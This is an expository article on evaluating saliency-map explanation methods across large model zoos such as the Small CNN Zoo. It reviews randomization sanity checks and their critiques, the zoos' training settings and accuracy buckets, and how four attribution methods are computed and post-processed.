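# Testing explanation methods on large populations of small trained networks

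## Why test an explanation method on thousands of networks

A model zoo is a large collection of trained neural networks, stored with the settings that produced each one. Researchers use zoos to test explanation methods, which take a trained network and an input and return an account of why the network gave its output. Most tests of these methods look at one network or a handful. With a zoo, researchers can run the same method on thousands of networks and see how its explanations vary with the settings that produced them.

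These networks are usually convolutional networks, a standard design for classifying images. A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The first layer slides a small grid of numbers, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the small grid by the number beneath it and adds up the products. If the small grid has the right numbers, the sum is large wherever the image has, say, a vertical edge. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and the last layer turns the result into one score per class. The numbers in the small grids and in the last layer are the network's weights.

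The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs batches of labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Before training, someone chooses the hyperparameters, which include the rule for updating the weights (the optimizer), the size of each adjustment (the learning rate), and the share of units to switch off at random during training (the dropout rate). A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. The order of the images is also random, and a single number called the random seed determines both the order and the initial weights. Test accuracy is the share of images outside the training set that the trained network labels correctly.

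The most common explanation for image classifiers is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the output. For a photograph of a bird, the map may highlight the beak and the wing. The simplest method, the gradient method, measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Many other methods build on it.

Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, because no programmer wrote the rule an ordinary trained network uses to tell a bird from a boat. Training produced that rule through millions of small adjustments. A map that highlights the bird matches what a person would look at, but the network may rely on the branch or the sky, in which case the map is wrong.

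### The sanity check of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. This is a weaker test than whether the map is correct, but it can be run without knowing the correct map. A network's learning is stored in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases it. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot have reflected what the network learned.

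They randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the layers one after another, from the output back to the image, and computed a new map after each step. In the independent version, they randomized a single layer and left the rest unchanged. They also ran a test that randomized the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new images. The weight tests covered Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, as well as small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks.

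Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of the similarity between two maps. Spearman rank correlation measures how similar the pixels' order of importance is in the two maps. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. Another measure compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

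The gradient method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's.

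Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input passed on one measure and failed on another, and much of the later dispute grew out of this. Both methods in effect multiply a gradient by the image, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but with the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

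Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no network or training, and found that several methods produced strikingly similar images. Their analysis of a tiny network with a single three-by-three filter suggests a reason. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge but stays constant across a smooth surface. Saliency maps from a convolutional network with random weights will therefore show edges too, and a viewer who sees the outline of the bird is apt to mistake it for an explanation.

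### Objections and repairs

Critics have mostly questioned whether a failed check shows a fault in the method, and few have disputed the basic idea. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network presumably highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then agree whether or not the method is sound.

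Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks on which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso's group of classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to a test accuracy of about 0.77. Guided Backpropagation, the method that had failed in 2018, now produced maps concentrated on the espresso, while its maps for a random network covered both halves. The method also passed on their MNIST variants, such as digits with an added rectangle or circle. This is good evidence that the 2018 verdict on Guided Backpropagation does not hold for every task, but weaker evidence that the method is sound, because they showed example maps and judged them largely by eye, a practice the original check was meant to replace. They concluded that the check, when done carefully,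 may be too weak to separate one method from another.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined why occlusion tests and randomization tests disagree. An occlusion test blurs the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how fast the class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does much worse under randomization. They traced the disagreement to two faults in the randomization test.

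One fault lies in the similarity measure. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor shrinks to almost nothing. A method that returned pure static would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, so part of the gradient method's success in 2018 may come from its noisiness.

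The other fault is that the check randomizes the top layers first, which leaves the lower layers working as before. If those lower layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lawn dark both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues give a formula for this. If the signals in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of signals, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a positive sum after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the output of one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a good map should hardly change. They concluded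 that the check can serve as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights matter to a map, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass.

The result of the check can also depend on whether the maps keep their signs and on how similar two maps must be to count as the same. Binder and colleagues recount that Sundararajan and Taly tested Integrated Gradients with the signs kept and that it passed. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, objected that the original check set no threshold for "similar enough" and used only a few images. They proposed averaging over a whole dataset and counting two maps as different when their SSIM falls below 0.99. Averaging is a clear improvement, but the threshold is lenient because it counts a pair at 0.97 as different, even though the scale they borrowed from image-quality research rates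 such a pair as a good match to the human eye.

The most thorough attempt at repair came from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To deal with noise, their first variant averages each map over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image before comparing maps. This shrank the largest SSIM gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The small change suggests that such noise accounts for only a modest part of the differences between methods. Their second variant randomizes the whole network and measures the fractional rise in the map's entropy (disorder), instead of comparing maps. None of the ten methods came out best across the tasks they tried.

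### How the check stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the check, usually with a caveat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls the check a "complementary diagnostic tool" and refers to its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the cascading design but leaves out SSIM because of the findings of Binder and colleagues.

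This year's results show the same ambiguities. In *FedXCrop* (2026), an applied study of crop-disease detection, Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomization of the final classifier had a correlation of 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier layers were randomized too. The study counts this as a partial failure, but given the argument about intact lower layers, even a faithful map should show some of that persistence. The ambiguity is starker in an experiment in *qZACH-ViT* (2026). After full randomization, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a plain failure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches dropped to 0.109, about the level expected by chance.

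Researchers now also compare trained and random networks to test methods other than saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a language model's internal activity into separate features. Another language model then describes each feature in words. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. A different measure did distinguish the two. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words or word fragments in later layers, which did not happen in the random models.

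*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scan experiment that found "activity" in a dead fish, argues from such cases that analysts should compare every explanation with what the same method returns for a randomized network, and treat this comparison as "a low bar". The paper also lists variation across seeds and hyperparameters as one way an explanation can mislead. Checking one trained network against its scrambled copy cannot measure that variation.

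### What a population adds

Binder and colleagues also objected that the check relies on a scrambled network, which is implausible and which no one would deploy, so it is unclear what practical question the comparison helps answer. In a model zoo, both networks in a comparison are trained. One can compare the maps for the same image from networks trained with different optimizers, which is closer to the choices practitioners face.

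Comparing only two networks would tell researchers little about how a training choice affects an explanation method. If the map changes when they switch the optimizer, the change might occur only at that learning rate, or only without dropout. With thousands of networks, they can compare the two optimizers at many learning rates and dropout rates and average the differences. They can also see whether a method's maps shift a little in most networks or a great deal in a few, and whether weak and strong networks behave alike. If the designers of the zoo drew each hyperparameter independently at random, the comparison resembles a randomized trial in medicine. The networks with one optimizer do not systematically differ from the others in their remaining settings, so researchers can attribute an average difference in the maps to the optimizer.

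Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*. Training a large network thousands of times takes too much compute, so they used collections of 30,000 networks from the Small CNN Zoo, a public set of very small convolutional networks. They measured how each hyperparameter affected the predictions and the explanation maps, as a drug trial measures the effects of a drug.

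Training many networks still doesn't give us the correct map, so Karimi and colleagues judged maps against the predictions instead. They reasoned that if a map explains a prediction, a training choice that strongly affects one should strongly affect the other. This is a reasonable expectation, but it may not always hold, because two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons, and faithful maps should then differ.

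The training procedure turns a configuration into a trained network. The network takes an image and returns a prediction, which is a score for each class. The explanation method takes the network, the image and the predicted class, and returns a map. With the random seed fixed, all of these steps are deterministic, so any difference between two maps for the same image must come from a difference between the configurations. That difference can affect the map by changing the prediction, or through the weights alone. To measure how much of the effect occurs in each way, Karimi and colleagues held the image constant, varied the configuration across the zoo, and compared how much the predictions changed with how much the maps changed.

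## How the networks are produced

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, tested whether a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights alone. They trained about 30,000 small networks on each of four image datasets and released them all as the Small CNN Zoo, which Karimi and colleagues later used. The study needed inaccurate networks as well as accurate ones, and the zoo contains a great many inaccurate ones.

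### One small architecture

Every network in the zoo has the same architecture, with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by global average pooling and a dense layer. Each filter is a small sliding grid of numbers that produces its own grid of sums, so each convolutional layer outputs 16 grids. Global average pooling replaces each of the last 16 grids with its average, which leaves 16 numbers per image. The dense layer then computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of these 16 numbers plus a constant called a bias. Each filter also has a bias.

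Unterthiner and colleagues give the total number of trainable parameters as 4,970 and leave the size of the filters to their published code, but the size follows from the total. Suppose each filter is $k$ numbers wide and $k$ high. The images are grayscale, so a filter in the first layer covers one grid and has $k^2$ weights. A filter in the second or third layer covers all 16 grids from the layer below and has $16k^2$ weights. The whole network then has

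$$16(k^2+1) + 2\cdot 16(16k^2+1) + 10(16+1) = 528k^2 + 218$$

parameters, and this equals 4,970 only if $k = 3$. Layer by layer, the count is as follows.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 16 × 9 = 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Second convolutional layer | 16 × 9 × 16 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Third convolutional layer | 16 × 9 × 16 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Dense layer | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
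| Whole network | 4,912 | 58 | 4,970 |

Unterthiner and colleagues kept the network this small because they fed all its parameters into another program that had to predict its accuracy. The small size limits what the networks can learn. The best reach about 56 percent test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 78 percent on the SVHN house numbers. They report that the smallest convolutional networks known to exceed 90 percent on CIFAR-10 have about 200 times as many parameters, and those networks also receive the photographs in colour.

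Networks this small don't overfit. Their accuracy is about the same on the training images as on the test images, even when trained on only a tenth of the data. The zoo therefore can't be used to test how an explanation method behaves on a network that has memorized its training images, as larger networks can.

### The datasets and the settings

The four datasets are MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which has photographs of digits from house numbers. Each has ten classes. Unterthiner and colleagues converted the colour images to grayscale so that the same architecture would fit every dataset. The architecture can also take images of different sizes, because it averages each grid to a single number and the dense layer always receives 16 numbers. The researchers scaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1 and did not add altered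 copies of images to the training sets.

For each dataset, they drew 30,000 configurations at random and trained one network with each, using a single random seed per configuration. They drew every setting independently from the following ranges.

| Setting | Possible values | How drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, Adam, RMSProp | equal chances |
| Activation function | ReLU, hyperbolic tangent | equal chances |
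| Type of initial weights | Xavier normal, He normal, orthogonal, normal, truncated normal | equal chances |
| Share of the training images | 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% | equal chances |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05 | log-uniform |
| Variance of the initial weights | 0.001 to 0.5 | log-uniform |
| L2 penalty | 0.00000001 to 0.01 | log-uniform |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 | uniform |

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. Adam and RMSProp also adjust each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. The activation function is applied to every sum that a filter produces. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, and the hyperbolic tangent maps all sums into the range from −1 to 1. The five types of initial weights are different ways of generating the random starting values. The L2 penalty discourages large weights by adding a term for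 their size to the error that training reduces.

A log-uniform draw gives each factor of ten in the range the same probability, so half of the learning rates lie below 0.005. With an ordinary uniform draw, only about 9 percent would lie below 0.005, and the zoo would have few networks that learned slowly.

The table omits the type of initial bias, although Karimi and colleagues list it as a hyperparameter. Biases started at zero in every network, so this setting cannot cause differences in predictions or maps.

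Unterthiner and colleagues discarded runs that failed numerically, for example because a gradient became infinite. That left 119,981 of 120,000 networks: 29,996 for MNIST, 29,999 each for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 29,987 for SVHN. The 19 lost runs are far too few to upset the balance of the random draws. If thousands of runs with high learning rates had crashed, the surviving ones would have been an unusual group, and comparisons with them would have been misleading.

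The documentation of the released files, *dnn predict accuracy*, describes nine checkpoints for each network, which are copies of its weights saved during the training run. Each checkpoint is stored as a row of 4,970 numbers, and a separate file lists the settings used to produce it. With these files, anyone can rebuild a network, run it on a new image and compute a saliency map. The original study didn't need saliency maps, but being able to compute them made the zoo useful to Karimi and colleagues.

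### 86 epochs, converged or not

Unterthiner and colleagues trained every network for 86 epochs, or passes through the training images. They deliberately did not stop at convergence or at a target accuracy, because they wanted their findings to hold for half-trained networks too. Karimi and colleagues instead write that the networks trained "until convergence (or a maximum of 86 epochs)", which suggests that each run ended once the network stopped improving. The account from Unterthiner and colleagues is the better source because they ran the training.

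The lack of a stopping rule doesn't change the numbers in the later study, because Karimi and colleagues analysed the networks as they found them, but it does affect how to interpret a difference between two networks. With a stopping rule, a network with a low learning rate would have trained for longer and might have ended up much like a faster one. In the zoo, both stopped after 86 epochs, when the slower one may still have been improving. If their saliency maps differ, the learning rate may have led them to different solutions, or the slower one may have needed more training.

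The same problem is more serious for the share of training images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a network that used all of them for 86 epochs processed about 5.2 million images, counting repeats, while a network that used a tenth processed about 516,000. Unless its batches were also smaller, the second network made only a tenth as many weight updates. Differences attributed to less data in this zoo therefore also reflect less training.

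The least accurate networks are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A network at 15 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have permanently stopped improving, or it may have been improving slowly when its run ended. Checking whether the weights still changed between the last checkpoints could partly separate the two cases. Without such a check, it's unsafe to assume that an inaccurate network's map describes a rule the network had settled on.

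Training every network for 86 epochs makes causal comparisons clearer. Under a stopping rule, the hyperparameters would determine how long each network trained, so comparing two settings would also mean comparing two training times. With a fixed length, the effect of a setting is the difference it makes after 86 epochs.

### How accurate the networks are

Karimi and colleagues sorted the networks for each dataset by test accuracy and divided them into eight accuracy buckets. Each of the lowest four buckets holds a fifth of the networks, about 6,000. The buckets get smaller towards the top, and the last one holds the best 1 percent, about 300 networks. The table gives each bucket's range of test accuracy in percent.

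| Percentile | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 5–15 | 7–17 | 4–11 | 1–11 |
| 20–40 | 15–25 | 17–19.5 | 11–35 | 11–47 |
| 40–60 | 25–33 | 19.5–19.6 | 35–73 | 47–68 |
| 60–80 | 33–38 | 19.6–33 | 73–89 | 68–76 |
| 80–90 | 38–46 | 33–51 | 89–95 | 76–82 |
| 90–95 | 46–50 | 51–59 | 95–96 | 82–84 |
| 95–99 | 50–52 | 59–65 | 96–97 | 84–85 |
| 99–100 | 50–57 | 65–78 | 97–98 | 85–88 |

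The two highest CIFAR-10 ranges overlap in the original. The last one presumably starts at 52.

With ten equally common classes, a network that gives the same answer for every image is right 10 percent of the time. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a fifth of the networks score 11 percent or less. On CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy in the collection is around 10 percent. The lowest scores are odd because they are far below chance. A network that scores 1 percent on Fashion MNIST must be responding to the images and getting them systematically wrong.

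SVHN looks different because its classes are not equally common. The largest class makes up about 19 percent of the images, so a network that always names that digit scores about 19 percent. All the networks in the bucket from the 40th to the 60th percentile score between 19.5 and 19.6 percent. Nearly all of them probably give that one answer, since some 6,000 networks with different settings would otherwise be unlikely to land within a tenth of a point of each other. Unterthiner and colleagues also think that many SVHN networks ended up this way. Counting the two buckets below, about 18,000 of the 30,000 SVHN networks do no better than a program that always names the most common digit.

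A network that calls every picture a "1" is a problem for a test of explanation methods, because nothing in a particular picture accounts for its answer. A saliency method will still return a map, because it computes one for any network and any image, but the map can't explain the answer. Averaging over all 30,000 networks mixes these maps with maps from networks that do use the image. Dividing the networks by accuracy, as Karimi and colleagues did, is therefore essential.

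### What random sampling buys and what it costs

Random draws make comparisons resemble a randomized trial, and they also cover the ranges of the settings much more finely than a grid would. A grid has a few values for each setting and a network trained with every combination. The four settings in the zoo with a fixed list of values already give 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. With 30,000 networks, that leaves about 250 for each combination, enough for only four values of each of the other four settings (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256). The grid would therefore include only four learning rates, whereas the zoo has close to 30,000.

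For each dataset, the zoo contains about 10,000 networks per optimizer, 15,000 per activation function and 6,000 per type of initial weights. Even a small average effect should stand out in groups this large.

Random draws often combine settings that no practitioner would put together. Karimi and colleagues call the ranges natural and say that they resemble standard practice. That is fair for most individual settings, but much less so for the combinations. Three in four networks learned from only part of the training set, and almost three in ten had a dropout rate above 0.5, which is severe for layers with only 16 filters. A practitioner would change the settings after a bad result, but nobody tuned the networks in the zoo.

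Whether a network learns depends mostly on how its hyperparameters combine, so removing a single bad setting would not eliminate the failures. When Unterthiner and colleagues tried to predict test accuracy from the hyperparameters, the learning rate alone accounted for 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the variation, and each of the other settings alone accounted for about as little. All of them together accounted for 92 to 94 percent. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the networks trained with SGD did clearly worse as a group than those trained with Adam or RMSProp, but the Adam and RMSProp networks fell into two clusters, one performing well and the other near chance.

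One remedy is to analyse only the accurate networks, but Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by performance makes the hyperparameters depend on one another. Suppose we keep the top 1 percent on CIFAR-10 and compare optimizers. Few SGD networks will remain, and those that do probably had other favourable settings, such as a high learning rate. The comparison between SGD and Adam is then partly a comparison between learning rates. As Karimi and colleagues point out, the question becomes what the optimizer does among settings that give at least a certain accuracy. That may well be the more useful question, since people deploy good networks, but the answer no longer comes from a clean randomized comparison.

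### Other small zoos

In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 convolutional networks and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights to try to infer the training choices from the weights. They found that how a network is initialized leaves the clearest trace in its weights. They also varied the architecture, using three to five layers and filters of different sizes. Researchers could therefore use this zoo to study how the number of layers affects a saliency map, which they cannot do with the Small CNN Zoo. However, the 16,000 networks cover many more kinds of variation, so fewer are available for any one comparison.

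Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, released 27 populations of networks, or zoos, containing 50,360 networks in total, trained on eight image datasets. Most of the zoos use one of two small convolutional architectures. The smaller has 2,464 parameters for grayscale images and 2,864 for colour images, and the larger has 10,853. Three other zoos contain much bigger networks. Training all the networks took around 30,000 CPU hours.

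The networks come from grids of settings, with several networks trained for each combination. The MNIST grid has four ways of setting the initial weights, four activation functions, and two values each for the optimizer, learning rate, weight penalty and dropout rate, which makes 256 combinations. In one population, or zoo, each combination has ten networks with newly drawn random seeds, while in another every combination uses the same ten seeds. A third zoo has a thousand networks that differ only in their seed. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of chance, which is difficult with one network per combination. But the grid is coarse. Two learning rates, for example, are too few to show whether an effect grows steadily or appears suddenly somewhere between them.

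Choosing settings from a grid also produces some poor networks. Schürholt and colleagues chose values that could work in at least some combinations, but they acknowledge that some of the resulting configurations are unpromising. In the MNIST zoo with freshly drawn seeds, the average accuracy is 79.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 30.7 points. For the smaller architecture on CIFAR-10, the average is 35.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points. In the zoos with varied settings, most pairs of networks give the same answer on either about 10 percent of the images or about 90 percent. A mixture of networks that learned the task and networks that did not would produce roughly this pattern.

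Schürholt and colleagues saved each small network before training and after each of its 50 epochs, so the weak networks are easier to examine here. Researchers can use the 51 checkpoints to see whether a network had stopped improving. They could also compute a saliency map at every checkpoint to see how it changes as the network learns.

The same release includes a "sparsified twin" of each network, a version with many of its weights removed. *Sparsified Model Zoo Twins* (2023) develops this idea by applying two methods to the final state of each network in the zoos of Schürholt and colleagues. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, up to a chosen share. This usually lowers the accuracy, so the network then trains further on the original images. Variational dropout adds noise to the weights during extra training and removes those that turn out not to matter. All the original settings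 except the learning rate stay the same.

The twins are useful for testing explanation methods because each pruned network has a known original. If the two give the same predictions but their maps differ, the difference must come from the pruning or the extra training. The Small CNN Zoo has no such pairs, so a comparison there has to average over many networks that differ in several settings at once.

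### Which zoos researchers use now

The main users of these collections work on weight-space learning, a field that treats the weights of trained networks as data. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) still list the Small CNN Zoo among the field's representative benchmarks, six years after its release, along with the zoos of Eilertsen and colleagues and Schürholt and colleagues, and the sparsified collection. A newer entry, by Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), has 10,000 networks that use LeNet-5, a classic small design. These networks learned to tell apart different pairs of images but share the same training settings, so researchers cannot use them to study how a hyperparameter affects a map. Han and colleagues don't count how often researchers use each zoo, but they report that most methods in the field have been tried only on small or medium-sized networks.

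The survey lists a size of 320,000 for the collection of Eilertsen and colleagues and 30,000 per dataset for the Small CNN Zoo, but the first figure is the number of snapshots and the second is the number of networks. The Small CNN Zoo has more than seven times as many networks. The survey also lists over 50,000 "architecture variants" for Schürholt and colleagues, but they trained about 50,000 networks with three basic architectures.

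Some of the biggest collections in the survey can't be used to test saliency maps. One has more than 1.4 million networks for the ImageNet photographs alone, but each network stores a single picture in its weights and outputs the colour at a given position. These networks make no class predictions for a saliency map to explain.

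## From a network to an explanation map

Karimi and colleagues ran four saliency methods on the Small CNN Zoo: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. All four start from the score of one class and work backwards towards the image. Let $x$ be the image, $x_i$ one of its pixels, and $S_c(x)$ the network's score for class $c$. The softmax function converts a network's ten scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

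Each map explains the score for one class, and Karimi and colleagues chose whichever class the network predicted. That is what a user would normally ask about, but it complicates comparisons across a population. If one network labels a picture a cat and another labels it a dog, the first map explains the cat score and the second explains the dog score. The maps may then differ even if both networks respond to the picture in much the same way. The choice also links maps to predictions, because a hyperparameter that changes the predicted class also changes which score the map explains. Always explaining the correct class would remove that link, but many maps would then explain classes that the networks didn't predict.

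### The four methods

The plain gradient gives each pixel the score

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the gradient for a pixel is 0.5, making the pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it only describes the effect of small changes. If a class score rises by the same amount as a pixel's brightness from 0 to 0.5 and then levels off, the gradient at a brightness of 1 is zero, although the pixel has added 0.5 to the score. Levelling off is a concern in this zoo because half the networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens at both ends.

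SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} G_i(x+\varepsilon_m),$$

where each $\varepsilon_m$ is a fresh grid of random noise. Karimi and colleagues point readers to PAIR's *Saliency Library*, public code from a research group at Google, for implementations of their methods. Its default is 25 copies, with a noise level of 0.15 relative to the image's range of pixel values. For an image that runs from −1 to 1, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.3. By default the library also averages the squares of the gradients, which makes every value in the map positive. Unless every network receives the same noisy copies, some of the difference between two SmoothGrad maps will come from the noise.

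Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off problem. It compares the image with a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G_i\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

In the example above, with a baseline brightness of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the pixel gets a score of 0.5, exactly what it added. For a whole image, the pixel scores likewise sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a series of blended images. Keras' programming tutorial *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* cites a recommendation of 20 to 1,000 steps.

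The choice of baseline affects how much the maps of different networks agree. With a black baseline, the background of an MNIST digit equals the baseline, so every background pixel scores zero in every network. The maps then agree over most of the image regardless of what the networks learned. With a baseline of zeros, which is mid-grey on the zoo's scale from −1 to 1, the background can receive nonzero scores.

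Grad-CAM looks inside the network instead of going all the way back to the pixels. It uses the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces, normally the last such layer, as in the definition by Barkan (2023). Call the 16 grids $A^1$ to $A^{16}$, and let $N$ be the number of positions in each. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score across its positions, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero:

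$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_u}, \qquad M_u = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_u\Big).$$

The resulting map has one value per grid position $u$ and usually needs enlarging to the size of the image.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. For one image and all 30,000 networks trained on a dataset, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM each need 30,000 backward passes. SmoothGrad with 25 copies needs 750,000, and Integrated Gradients needs between 600,000 and 30 million. This much computation is feasible because the networks are so small.

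### Grad-CAM in the zoo's architecture

Grad-CAM is unusually simple in the Small CNN Zoo because its networks use global average pooling followed by a single dense layer. The derivation below follows from that architecture and does not come from Karimi and colleagues. It assumes that Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer's output after the activation function, and the class score before softmax.

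Let $w_{ck}$ be the dense layer's weight from grid $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias of that class. After pooling, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u A^k_u.$$

Raising any single entry of grid $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_{ck}/N$ times that amount. The gradient is the same at every position, so its average is also $w_{ck}/N$, and this is the grid's weight $\alpha_k$. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map therefore sums to

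$$\sum_u\sum_k \frac{w_{ck}}{N}A^k_u = S_c - b_c.$$

The unprocessed map divides the class score, minus its bias, among the positions in the image. Unlike the plain gradient, Grad-CAM therefore has an exact link to the prediction in this architecture. The weights are also the same for every image, so two images that a network assigns to the same class get different maps only because their grids differ.

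The map does not show the bias. If a network trained on SVHN always predicts the most common digit because that digit has a large bias, the map leaves out the cause of the prediction. The remaining values may be tiny, but rescaling the map for viewing will make them look like any other explanation.

Removing the negative values can also discard different kinds of evidence depending on the network's activation function. After ReLU, the grids contain no negative numbers, so a negative value on the map must come from a negative dense weight. With the hyperbolic tangent, the grids can contain negative numbers, so a positive weight can also produce a negative value.

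Karimi and colleagues show predictions as probabilities, after softmax. If the gradients also started from the probability $q_c$ instead of the score, the weights would become

$$\alpha_k = \frac{q_c}{N}\Big(w_{ck} - \sum_j q_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

A map computed after softmax would show what favours the predicted class over a weighted average of all ten classes. A filter that raises all ten scores equally would disappear from this map but could dominate one computed before softmax. The sum $S_c - b_c$ applies only to a map computed before softmax.

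### What processing removes

The raw maps need preparation before they can be compared. Karimi and colleagues followed Adebayo and colleagues in clipping values above the 99th percentile, normalizing each map, and setting negative values to zero. The normalization presumably keeps zero at zero, because shifting the lowest value to zero would leave no negative values to remove. PAIR provides a function that clips a map at a chosen percentile and scales it to between −1 and 1, leaving zero unchanged.

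Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* quotes the SmoothGrad paper's finding that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. Without clipping, those pixels would set the scale and the rest of the map would look almost blank. Clipping changes only about eight of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

The other two steps remove much more. The table shows two four-pixel maps, one from each of two networks that predict the same class for the same image. A slash separates each map's top row from its bottom row. With only four values, the 99th percentile is just below the largest one.

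| Step | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2 / −0.3, −0.3 |
| Clip above the 99th percentile | 3.94, 2 / 0, 0 | 0.394, 0.2 / −0.3, −0.3 |
| Divide by the largest value | 1, 0.51 / 0, 0 | 1, 0.51 / −0.76, −0.76 |
| Set negative values to zero | 1, 0.51 / 0, 0 | 1, 0.51 / 0, 0 |

The processed maps are identical, but the raw maps describe very different situations. Suppose the raw maps are Grad-CAM maps before negative values are removed. Map A sums to 6, so the image raised the class score 6 points above its bias. Map B sums to zero because the evidence in the bottom row cancels the evidence in the top row, so the class score equals the bias.

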